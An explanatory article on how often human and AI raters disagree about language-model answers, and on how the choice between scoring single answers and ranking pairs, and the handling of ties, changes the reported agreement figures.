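# Disagreement between human and AI raters, and how the evaluation format can favour a matching model

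## What raters are asked and how agreement is counted

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same prompt in many ways, and most prompts have no answer key. Developers therefore ask people or other language models to judge the answers, either by scoring one answer at a time or by choosing between two. People and AI models often favour different answers, and the same kind of rater can give one answer a higher score but choose the other when comparing the two. Developers use these judgements both to train models and to decide which model is best, so a model can look better simply because the test collects judgements in the same way as the training did.

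Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody has a formula for what people want from an answer, so developers collect preferences instead. This is practical because judging is much easier than writing. For example, someone who could never write a decent sonnet can often still tell which of two sonnets is better.

Developers use the judgements for training and testing. For training, they usually use them to build a reward model, a separate model that learns to score new answers. Developers can use these scores to train the original model further, or to choose among its answers without changing it. In best-of-n, for example, the model generates n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. For testing, the usual summary is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a model's answer beats a reference model's answer, with a tie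 counting as half a win. A model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses has a win rate of 50%, and so does a model with 100 ties.

A rater is a person or an AI model that judges answers (many papers say "annotator"). Human raters are recruited in different ways. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used 26 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid $18 an hour. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used 58 recruits, mostly graduate students, as well as votes from visitors to a public website. Companies that train the largest models buy ratings from specialist vendors, and Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small.

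An AI judge is a language model that does the same job as a human rater. Zheng and colleagues gave the practice its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and it appeals mostly because it costs less. Bansal and colleagues paid $1,000 for 6,000 human judgements (roughly 17 cents each) and $750 for about 71,000 (roughly one cent each) from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model of the time. According to Lambert, it is not publicly known how much of the data behind current models comes from people and how much from AI judges.

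### One pair of answers, two formats

A rating is a score for one answer, shown on its own. Bansal and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 7 and told raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own subjective judgement. A ranking is a choice between two answers shown together, sometimes with the option of a tie. Some papers call these two formats, or ways of asking for a judgement, "pointwise" and "pairwise".

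In an invented example, a user asks how to keep supermarket basil alive and gets two answers. The first tells the user to put the pot on a sunny windowsill and water it when the soil feels dry. The second gives the same advice at greater length and adds that the pot holds a dozen crowded seedlings, which do better in separate pots. A rater who sees the first answer alone finds it clear and correct and gives it a 5. Later the same rater sees the second alone, finds it correct but wordy, and gives it a 4. The two ratings imply a ranking in which the first answer wins. If both answers had received a 5, the implied ranking would be a tie.

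Now the rater sees both answers side by side and has to choose. The tip about separate pots stands out because the first answer lacks it, so the rater picks the second. The answers have not changed, but the top answer in the actual ranking differs from the one in the implied ranking.

Converting ratings to rankings discards information, because a 7 against a 1 yields the same ranking as a 5 against a 4. It also produces ties that no rater declared, since two answers often get the same score on a seven-point scale. When ranking answers directly, the human raters in Bansal and colleagues' study could choose "equal", but GPT-3.5-Turbo was instructed to pick one answer. The researchers asked it twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and recorded a tie whenever it picked a different answer the second time. A human tie therefore means that the rater saw no difference, while an AI tie in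 this experiment means that the order of presentation decided the choice.

Rankings, like ratings, can be recorded as numbers. Lambert describes a common five-point scale on which 1 means that answer A is much better, 3 means a tie and 5 means that answer B is much better. This is a ranking rather than a rating because the rater sees both answers together. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie.

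Neither format is clearly better. Scoring five answers to a prompt takes five ratings, but ranking every pair takes ten comparisons, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers. Lambert says the common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary data.

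### Counting agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two sets of verdicts match. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers, choosing one of three options for each pair. The invented counts below show how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

| | Rater 2: first | Rater 2: second | Rater 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: first** | 28 | 5 | 7 | 40 |
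| **Rater 1: second** | 9 | 20 | 11 | 40 |
| **Rater 1: tie** | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

The raters match on 28 + 20 + 12 = 60 pairs, so percent agreement is 60%. But two people who never read the answers would also match now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater chose "first", "second" and "tie" as often as they actually did, but without regard to the answers. Both raters say "first" on 40% of pairs, so by chance they would both say it on 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 of them. For "second" the product is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, and for ties it is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. The sum is 0.34, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.39, which means the observed agreement is about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

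A kappa of 0 means the raters agree as often as expected by chance, 1 means they agree perfectly, and a negative value means they agree less often than expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong, though these cut-offs are conventions.

"60% agreement" is hard to interpret on its own because the agreement expected by chance varies with the number of options. Raters choosing at random between two equally likely options agree half the time, so 60% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.20. With three equally likely options, they agree a third of the time, and the same 60% gives a kappa of 0.40.

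In only 14 of the 40 disagreements in the table do the raters pick opposite winners. In the other 26, one rater says "tie" and the other picks a winner, which seems like a milder disagreement. Bansal and colleagues give such cases half a point when they compare raters' rankings. That is reasonable, but it also raises the score expected from guessing. If raters choose at random among three equally likely options, they match exactly on 33% of pairs and earn half credit on another 44%. Their expected score is therefore 56%, so a score of 60% under this rule is barely better than guessing.

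Other researchers count a lone tie as full agreement, or drop every pair on which someone declared a tie. The 100 invented pairs then give four different headline figures:

| Rule for ties | Agreement | Chance level | Agreement after chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie matches only a tie | 60% | 34% | 0.39 |
| A tie against a winner earns half credit | 73% | 53% | 0.43 |
| A tie against a winner counts as agreement | 86% | 72% | 0.50 |
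| Drop all pairs with a tie | 77% | 51% | 0.54 |

Published agreement rates can also change greatly depending on how ties are counted. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to compare generated interview dialogues. On one set of comparisons, the judges agreed 30.5% of the time when their verdicts had to match exactly, and 86.5% of the time when a tie counted as agreement with any verdict. Zheng and colleagues are more careful than most because they report the chance level beside each result. Their GPT-4 judge matched human experts on 66% of first-turn votes with ties included, where chance is 33%, and on 85% with ties left out, where chance is 50%.

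Kappa and percent agreement can also differ a lot on the same data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, cites a case where agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 0.51. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report a larger gap in *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 AI judges, including models released in early 2026. On MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, they equate 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48 and attribute the difference to chance. Chance cannot explain the whole difference, because 85% agreement on three balanced options would give a kappa of 0.775. Their percentage leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, and their kappa apparently includes them, so the two numbers probably describe different sets of pairs.

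### Disagreement of raters and disagreement of formats

The arithmetic works on any two columns of verdicts, and researchers apply it to comparisons that have little to do with each other.

One comparison is between two raters, who may be two people, two AI judges, or one of each. Both judge the same pair in the same format, and the researcher counts how often they agree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that two small OpenAI models picked the same winner 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

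Agreement can also be measured between a rater's own verdicts when a question is repeated. When human raters in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) were given exact duplicates of questions, they gave the same verdict 82% of the time. Yagubyan put each ranking question to the same AI judge 50 times and found that on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from that judge's majority verdict. Half the questions had rates of about 5% or less, and one reached 56%. There were only 29 questions, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts in everyday comparisons are likely to be more consistent.

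This wavering limits how well any two raters can agree. If two raters hold exactly the same opinions, but each answers against them on a random 15% of two-option questions, they will match only about 75% of the time. A researcher who skips the repeat test could mistake the remaining 25% for a difference of opinion.

However, a judge can be consistent without judging well. A judge that always picks the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this bias in Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. It scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeat reliability but favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

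Finally, the researcher compares the two formats on a pair of answers by checking the ranking implied by the ratings against the ranking that raters gave directly. If the two rankings differ, the pair is a format conflict. If both rankings have a winner and the winners differ, as with the basil answers, the pair is also a reversal.

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings conflicted with rankings on about 60% of pairs, among human raters and, separately, within GPT-3.5-Turbo. This widely quoted figure measures conflict between the two formats, and the rate at which humans and AI disagree can't be calculated from it. People and an AI judge could agree on every ranking while each group's ratings contradicted its own rankings 60% of the time, or disagree on every ranking with no format conflict on either side.

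Some of the conflict between the human ratings and rankings may be ordinary disagreement between people, because thirteen workers gave the ratings and thirteen others gave the rankings. This doesn't apply to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which gave both.

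## How often human and AI raters prefer different answers

Bansal and colleagues also compared people with GPT-3.5-Turbo directly, with both using the same format. For each of 500 pairs of answers, they collected rankings from four crowd workers and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and for each of 1,000 single answers, they collected ratings from four workers and the model. The reference label was the first three workers' majority vote for rankings and their rounded average for ratings. The researchers then checked how closely the fourth worker and GPT-3.5-Turbo each matched it.

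On rankings, the fourth worker scored 62.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 60.5%. On ratings, the fourth worker differed from the reference by 1.08 points on average, and GPT-3.5-Turbo by 0.9. By both measures, GPT-3.5-Turbo differed from people about as much as people differed from each other. The widely quoted 60% is a separate figure, the rate at which ratings and rankings conflict.

Both ranking scores are poor, though, because guessing also scores well when ties earn half credit. The workers called 30.9% of pairs a tie when ranking, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts came out as ties on 47.1%. Guessing at random, with "first", "second" and "tie" used as often as each rater used them, would score about 55% for the fourth worker and 57% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If about 31% of the reference labels are ties, a judge that called every pair a tie would score about 65%, higher than both the fourth worker and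 GPT-3.5-Turbo, because it would earn full credit on those pairs and half credit on the rest.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's smaller gap from the human average is weak evidence that it rated better than the fourth worker. It gave most answers a 5 or a 6, and most human scores were above 4, so it could stay close to the average without telling good answers from bad ones. For example, if the reference scores were 4, 5, 6 and 7 in equal numbers, a judge that gave every answer a 6 would be off by only 1 point on average. A person who uses the whole scale risks landing further from the average.

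Zheng and colleagues got clearer results in the same year with GPT-4, a much stronger model, on the MT-Bench questions. In first-turn votes, GPT-4 agreed with human experts slightly more often (66% with ties and 85% without) than the experts agreed with each other (63% and 81%). Developers have long since replaced both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so these numbers don't describe current AI judges. But in several studies from 2026, an AI judge still agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with each other.

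### Newer judges on harder questions

Persuasion is a good test of AI raters because people disagree so much about it. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) steered a language model through chosen rhetorical moves and used an AI judge to decide which of the resulting arguments were convincing. To check the judge, they recruited 288 people online. Each person had to pick the winner in 10 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics, from a pool of 50 pairs. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, picked the majority's favourite on 72.0% of the pairs. Two people who saw the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

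In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) studied chatbots that book hotels and restaurants and adapt to the customer's personality. Another language model played the customer. For each of 175 pairs of conversations, two people said which chatbot the customer would find more satisfying, or that the two were about the same. The AI judges were GPT-5-mini and Gemma 4, an open model from Google. On average they agreed with a human rater 59.0% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 47.4% of the time. With ties left out, these figures rose to 76.3% and 65.1%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also higher between AI and human raters (0.525) than between the two humans (0.304).

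The human raters here were guessing what a language model with an assigned personality would like. People may well agree more when they judge answers to their own questions.

Human and AI raters agreed more often in a study of dementia care, where the human raters had relevant experience. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a model to talk with simulated patients who, for example, mistake a nurse for a relative or insist that they have already taken their pills. Six caregivers and four other specialists compared its responses with those of rival models, with three raters judging each of 400 pairs. The AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, a large Anthropic model released in April 2026, agreed with the human majority on 81.3% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.64. Agreement among the human raters was 0.52 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

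The 81.3% compares two kinds of rating, because people ranked the responses and Claude scored them. The researchers turned Claude's scores into a ranking and counted a difference of 0.05 or less (on a scale from 0 to 1) as a tie. They chose that threshold by looking at the pairs that people had called ties, which were also in the data used to test it. This probably didn't improve the measured agreement much, since other thresholds between 0.03 and 0.08 changed kappa by less than 0.03.

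The broadest comparison, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), covers labels rather than preferences. It uses text-coding tasks from 14 published political science papers, such as deciding whether a speech uses moral rhetoric or whether a campaign message is negative. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in the field, labelled 100 texts per paper without discussing them. Thirteen AI models did the same with identical instructions, and 165 crowd workers labelled smaller samples.

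The study reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most with each other, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every AI model except the oldest, Mistral 7B from 2024, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, and the same models had an alpha between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The crowd workers agreed with the students less than the AI models did on both sets of tasks.

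An alpha of 0.29 is poor, but it doesn't by itself show that AI models can't do expert coding, because the student experts also agreed poorly with each other. On emotive rhetoric, the hardest task, the students agreed on 53.3% of the texts, slightly less than chance would predict. They also didn't get the training and discussion that a professional coding team would, so an AI model that matches them might still fall short of a trained team. Nakamura and colleagues compared the students' labels with those of the original coders for three papers and with those of specialists for two. They found no sign that these outsiders disagreed with the students more than the students disagreed with each other.

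### The advantage of being compared with a majority

An AI judge that agrees with people more than people agree with each other isn't necessarily a better judge than a person, because the comparison is sometimes unfair. Bamberger and colleagues compared the AI judge with a human majority, but compared each human with only one other human. A majority is easier to agree with because individual mistakes cancel out.

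Suppose every rater, human or AI, independently picks the better of two answers 80% of the time. Two humans agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Now take a panel of three humans. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The AI judge matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

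$$0.8 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.104 \approx 0.738$$

The AI judge matches the human majority 73.8% of the time, while two humans match each other 68% of the time, even though all of them are equally accurate. A bigger panel widens the gap because its majority is almost always right.

| How often each rater is right | Two humans agree | AI judge matches a majority of three | AI judge matches a very large majority |
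|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 60% |
| 70% | 58.0% | 61.4% | 70% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 73.8% | 80% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 87.8% | 90% |

This explains most of the result on persuasive arguments. The study had 288 people judge 10 pairs each, so each of the 50 pairs got about 58 votes, which is close to the last column. If two people agree 56% of the time, the average person agrees with a large majority at most about 67% of the time. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority 72% of the time. Its lead over a typical person therefore shrinks from 16 points to about 5, a difference of two or three pairs out of 50, which could easily be luck.

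Bamberger and colleagues knew the simple comparison was unfair, so they also ran a better one. They left out one participant at a time and checked whether GPT-5-mini agreed with the remaining people at least as well as that participant did. It did so 84.1% of the time. That figure includes every case where GPT-5-mini and the participant made the same choice. Another randomly chosen participant would score 78% on this test, with 56% from making the same choice and 22% from half of the remaining cases. So GPT-5-mini again looks slightly better than a typical person.

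The dementia study has a milder form of the same problem, because it compares Claude's verdicts with the majority verdict of three raters, while its human kappa compares individual raters with each other. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by comparing both the fourth worker and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same three-person reference.

In the booking study, Shoaeinaeini and colleagues compared their AI judges with single people, so a majority vote can't explain why the AI judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. The likely reason is that each person's verdict is very noisy, and the AI judges' verdicts are less so. When two people agree on 65.1% of the pairs without ties, even a perfect predictor of the more popular choice would match a single person on at most about 77% of them. The AI judges reached 76.3%. The two figures come from slightly different sets of pairs, so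 the match may be partly luck, but these judges seem to have been about as close to individual human raters as any judge could get.

They were good at predicting which chatbot most observers would call more satisfying, but the study had no real customers who could say whether the observers were right.

### Close pairs

Every agreement rate depends on which pairs of answers the researchers chose, because people and AI judges mostly agree when one answer is clearly better and mostly disagree when the answers are about equally good.

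Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain why with a standard model of comparisons called Bradley–Terry. Each answer $i$ has a hidden quality $\theta_i$, and the probability that a rater prefers it to answer $j$ depends only on the difference in quality:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

A rater picks the better answer 55% of the time when the difference in quality is 0.2, and 95% of the time when it is 3. Two raters who both follow this model agree on about 50% of pairs with the smaller difference and about 91% of pairs with the larger one. A researcher can therefore raise or lower the agreement rate between the same two raters by choosing easier or harder pairs.

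In the dementia study, for example, the ten human raters had a kappa of 0.78 when they compared the newly trained model with the much weaker model it started from. The same raters, doing the same task, had a kappa of 0.43 when they compared the new model with GPT-5.4, a strong OpenAI model.

AI judges have trouble with the same items as people. For each text in the political science study, Nakamura and colleagues set one student aside and checked whether the other two agreed. When those two agreed, the AI judges matched the third student 89% of the time on the more reliable tasks and 81% on the less reliable ones. When the two disagreed, the figures were 66% and 65%.

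With two possible labels, the third student always breaks the tie when the other two disagree. The last two figures therefore mean that when three students split two to one, the AI models gave the majority's label about two-thirds of the time. The models also disagreed more with each other on these texts. On the more reliable tasks, two randomly chosen models gave different labels to about 8% of the texts on which all the students agreed, and to about 25% of the texts on which the students split.

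An AI judge's agreement rate doesn't show which pairs it gets wrong, and this matters when choosing a judge. Brocai and Becker simulated several judges that all agreed with humans on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges' mistakes ranged from evenly spread over all pairs to concentrated on pairs with a large difference in quality. When the researchers used each judge's verdicts to rank all the items from best to worst, the judges that failed mostly on these easy pairs produced much worse rankings. Mixing up two nearly equal answers does little harm, but a judge that prefers a terrible answer to an excellent one has probably misunderstood what people want.

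Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the models being compared are close in quality, as the leading models often are. A judge that is only good at easy pairs can separate a strong model from a weak one, but it can't determine which of two strong models is better.

### Order, ties and scores

Some disagreements between human and AI raters consistently lean in one direction and have little to do with the content of the answers.

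The best-known case is the order in which the answers are presented. In Bansal and colleagues' data, all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's ties arose because swapping the two answers changed its verdict, so with a tie rate of 47.1%, the order decided nearly half of its verdicts.

Newer models still sometimes change their choice when the order of the answers is swapped, though many do it less. Brocai and Becker asked six small models from OpenAI, Mistral and Google to compare 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand, and 200 student essays by quality, showing them every pair in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice for 80% of the pairs. This fell to 66% for the quarter of pairs closest in quality and rose to 96% for the quarter furthest apart.

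When GPT-5.4-mini changed its choice, it favoured whichever text came first in 97% of cases on the school texts but only 3% on the essays. Both Mistral models also favoured opposite positions on the two tasks. Order bias is therefore hard to correct with a fixed adjustment, because one that works for one task could worsen the bias on another.

A model with strong order bias can rank texts about as well as a more consistent one. Gemma 3 4B, the least consistent of the six models, kept its choice on only 22% of the school-text pairs when the order was swapped. When the researchers counted its changed choices as ties and ranked the texts by the remaining choices, the ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept its choice on 78% of the pairs and reached 0.69. Across all six models and both tasks, overall consistency predicted ranking quality only weakly, while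 consistency on the easiest pairs predicted it well. With only 12 data points, the weak relationship could be stronger than it looks.

People and AI judges also differ in how often their verdicts are ties, but which has more ties depends on the study. In the booking study, people said "about the same" in 22% of their verdicts, while GPT-5-mini did so for 7.4% of pairs and Gemma 4 for 0.6%. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5-Turbo had 47.1% ties and people had 30.9%. These figures don't show that AI models have become more decisive since 2023, because the studies recorded ties differently. GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't declare a tie, so its ties were pairs where its choice changed when the order of the answers was swapped. The judges in the booking study could declare a tie but saw each pair in only one randomly chosen order, so nobody knows how many of their other verdicts would have changed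 if the order had been swapped.

In the booking and dementia studies, most disagreements arose when humans called a tie and the model picked a winner. Gemma 4 matched the human verdict 59.7% of the time in the booking study. In more than half of the remaining cases, the human said "about the same" and Gemma 4 picked a winner. It picked the opposite winner in about 18% of all verdicts. In the dementia study, Claude and the human majority differed on 75 of the 400 pairs. The humans had called a tie on 51 of these, and Claude picked the opposite winner on the other 24, or 6% of all pairs.

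When rating answers, people and AI judges also differ in how they use the scale. In Bansal and colleagues' study, both gave about 80% of the answers a score above 4 on the seven-point scale. But people gave a large share of the answers a 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave that score to fewer than 5%. If a person gives an answer a 7 and the AI judge gives it a 6, they may well be rating it as equally good but using the top of the scale differently.

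A constant difference between human and AI scores doesn't matter when one judge compares two models, since it affects both models equally. Giving many answers the same score is a bigger problem, because the judge may still prefer one of two answers it scored equally, and its ratings can't show that preference. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings implied a tie on 57.4% of pairs, compared with 40.8% for human ratings, largely because it gave so many answers a 5 or a 6.

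### Different priorities

Human and AI raters can also disagree because they give different weight to the same qualities. Song and colleagues examined the 24 pairs on which Claude and the human majority picked opposite winners. In most of them, one response sounded more natural and the other followed good care practice more closely. Claude tended to give higher scores for an explicit care strategy and attention to safety, while people sometimes preferred the more natural response even though it was less structured.

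The human raters also had different priorities. In the close comparison with GPT-5.4, some said they cared most about fluent, natural conversation. Others cared more about calming the patient and getting safely to the next step, such as taking a pill, so two raters could agree about a response's qualities but disagree about whether it was better.

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study how evaluators weigh different qualities separately from how they judge each one. Reviewers of scientific papers often score soundness, presentation and contribution, then give an overall score. Researchers can use many such reviews to estimate how reviewers usually combine the separate scores into the overall one. They often assume a weighted average, but Kitch and Shah assume only that a higher score on one quality never lowers the overall score. This allows for a reviewer who, for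 example, cares about novelty only when the paper is sound.

They applied this method to reviews written by people, by GPT-4o and by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Compared with Llama, GPT-4o combined the separate scores more like people did and was more consistent from one review to the next. Both models date from 2024, so the result is better evidence about the method than about current AI reviewers. Still, it shows that AI judges can have different priorities, some closer to people's than others.

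Human reviewers vary a lot too. Using reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of accept-or-reject decisions would change if every reviewer kept their separate scores but combined them in the way typical of the group. This estimate relies on a simplified model of how the conference makes decisions, so the true number could be quite different. But if people with the same training and the same form disagree this much about what matters, an AI judge can't match all of them.

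### When disagreement is high

A disagreement rate of 30% or 40% between people and an AI judge may only reflect how much people disagree with each other. GPT-5-mini went against the majority on 28% of the persuasion pairs, but a typical participant would have done so on about a third of them. These numbers don't justify calling the AI judge unreliable and the participants reliable.

Unclear instructions can also make disagreement look like a problem with the AI. In one of the political science tasks, the three students' alpha was only about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the students' alpha rose to 0.64. Agreement between the students and most of the recent AI models rose too, with several models reaching 0.54 to 0.64. Much of the earlier disagreement apparently came from the instructions. Mistral 7B and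 another small model got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer and more complicated.

"High disagreement" is a fair description when an AI judge agrees with people clearly less than people agree with each other, and both figures come from the same items, format and rule for ties. Mistral 7B fits this description on political texts. The description is also fair when the judge contradicts people on items where they agree with each other. In the booking study, both human raters picked the same winner on roughly 70 of the 175 pairs, and each AI judge contradicted them on 7 or 8 of those, about one in ten, which is low but not negligible. The study's figure of less than 5% is lower because it divides by all 175 pairs, including those on which the two people disagreed and the AI judge couldn't contradict both.

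Even a modest disagreement rate can change which model wins if the disagreements all favour the same model. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and an AI judge agrees with them on 80% of prompts. If the disagreements are spread evenly, A loses a fifth of its wins and gains a fifth of B's, so it still wins on 56% of prompts. But if the judge is biased towards something about B's style and every disagreement goes in B's favour, A wins on only 40%.

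## How often ratings and rankings of the same answers conflict

Ratings and rankings can conflict even when the same rater gives both. To measure how often this happens, Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, write five answers to each of about 5,200 prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers one at a time and also ranked them in pairs, which produced about 42,000 pairs judged in both formats. Two separate groups of crowd workers rated and ranked 500 of these pairs.

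For each pair, the researchers converted the ratings into an implied ranking $h$ and compared it with the direct ranking $r$:

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r = h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pair counts as consistent only if both formats give exactly the same result, so $C = 0$ when one format gives a tie and the other a winner. The consistency rate is the average of $C$ over all pairs, and the pairs with $C = 0$ are format conflicts.

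Here are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, as percentages of all pairs:

| | Ranking: tie | Ranking: first | Ranking: second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 27.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 57.4 |
| **Ratings: first** | 9.7 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 21.6 |
| **Ratings: second** | 9.7 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 21.0 |
| **Total** | 47.1 | 26.5 | 26.4 | 100 |

And here are the results for the crowd workers, where rounding leaves some totals off by a tenth or two:

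| | Ranking: tie | Ranking: first | Ranking: second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| **Ratings: first** | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| **Ratings: second** | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| **Total** | 30.9 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 100 |

Ratings and rankings agree in the cells on the diagonal, which add up to 42.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 40.6% for people, so the conflict rates are 58.0% and 59.4%. The paper's introduction swaps these two figures, but the difference is too small to matter, since the human rate has a margin of error of about 4 points with only 500 pairs.

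### What the 60% consists of

Bansal and colleagues don't report the breakdown below, but it follows from adding up the cells.

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats pick the same winner | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Ratings tie, ranking picks a winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Ratings pick a winner, ranking ties | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Reversal (the formats pick opposite winners) | 8.9% | 14.2% |

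In most conflicts, the two answers tie in one format and one of them wins in the other. This happens in 49.1% of all pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45.0% for people, out of total conflict rates of 58% and 59.4%. The answer with the higher rating loses the ranking in only 8.9% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 14.2% for people.

Ratings and rankings often conflict even when both produce a winner. In these cases, the two formats give the same winner 61.6% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 65.8% of the time for people, compared with 50% by chance. The human figure comes from only about 200 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 72%.

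Overall, ratings and rankings matched only a little more often than they would by chance. They matched on 42.0% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo, where chance would give 38%, and on 40.6% for people, where chance would give 33%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.11 for people.

Kappa is so low because ratings and rankings barely agree on which pairs are ties. If the two formats were unrelated, both would give a tie on 27.0% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's pairs, and the actual figure is 27.7%. For people, the figures are 12.6% and 13.3%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rankings tied 48% of the pairs it had rated equally and 46% of the pairs it had rated differently, so equal ratings tell you almost nothing about whether the ranking will be a tie.

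### Two kinds of tie

GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings tied when it gave two answers equal scores, but its rankings counted as ties when its choice changed with the order of the answers. There is no strong reason to expect the same pairs of answers to tie in both formats.

In 52.9% of the data, GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the same answer in both orders, so its preference was at least stable. When it rated the answers in these pairs, the ratings tied in 56% of cases, favoured the answer it had picked in 27% and favoured the other answer in 17%.

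The tie button for people who ranked answers was labelled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", but nothing discouraged the workers who rated answers from giving two of them the same score.

For the human ratings, the researchers averaged the scores of three workers and, judging by their worked examples, rounded the result to a whole number. Rounding turns some differences into ties and enlarges others. Averages of 5.67 and 6.33 both become 6 and tie. Averages of 5.33 and 5.67 become 5 and 6, so one answer wins, even though the gap between them is half as large as in the first pair.

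### Other problems with the comparison

Disagreement between the two groups of workers could explain much of the conflict between human ratings and rankings. The fourth worker's rankings scored 62.7% agreement with the majority of the other three, with half credit when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. Under the same rule, the human ratings score 63.1% agreement with the human rankings (40.6% full agreement plus half of the 45.0% with a tie on one side). Both scores are only 7 or 8 points above chance.

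The ratings predicted the majority's ranking about as well as one more person's ranking did. This comparison slightly favours the ratings, because they combine three workers' opinions, while the fourth worker's ranking reflects only one. Another panel of three rankers would probably have scored higher than 62.7%, so the format may well have added some conflict. But the study didn't include such a panel, so nobody can tell from its data how much of the 59.4% comes from the format.

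To check whether the result depended on which workers they included, the researchers recalculated the conflict rate four times, each time with a random three of the four workers. The rate had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which shows that no single worker was responsible for the result, though the two groups still disagreed.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's 58% doesn't have this problem, but the model's two prompts differed in more than the format. When rating, the model had to think step by step before giving a score, but when ranking, it had to print only its choice. It also had to rate each answer as a human would, whereas for the ranking it had to choose the preferred or "least wrong" one. Some of the conflict could come from these differences.

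Small changes to a prompt's wording can change verdicts even when the format stays the same. Yagubyan wrote two ranking prompts with the same meaning but different wording and tried both on ten pairs of answers of similar quality with two AI judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases.

Bansal and colleagues also varied GPT-3.5-Turbo's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and found that it made little difference. In a sample of 50 comparisons, the conflict rate was 58% for the original model, 54% for a later version and 50% for GPT-4. The paper gives these figures a margin of error of 4 points, but a sample of that size implies a margin of about 14, so GPT-4's true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. The results suggest that the conflict wasn't peculiar to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the sample is too small to show whether stronger models' ratings and rankings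 conflict less often.

### Conflicts on close pairs

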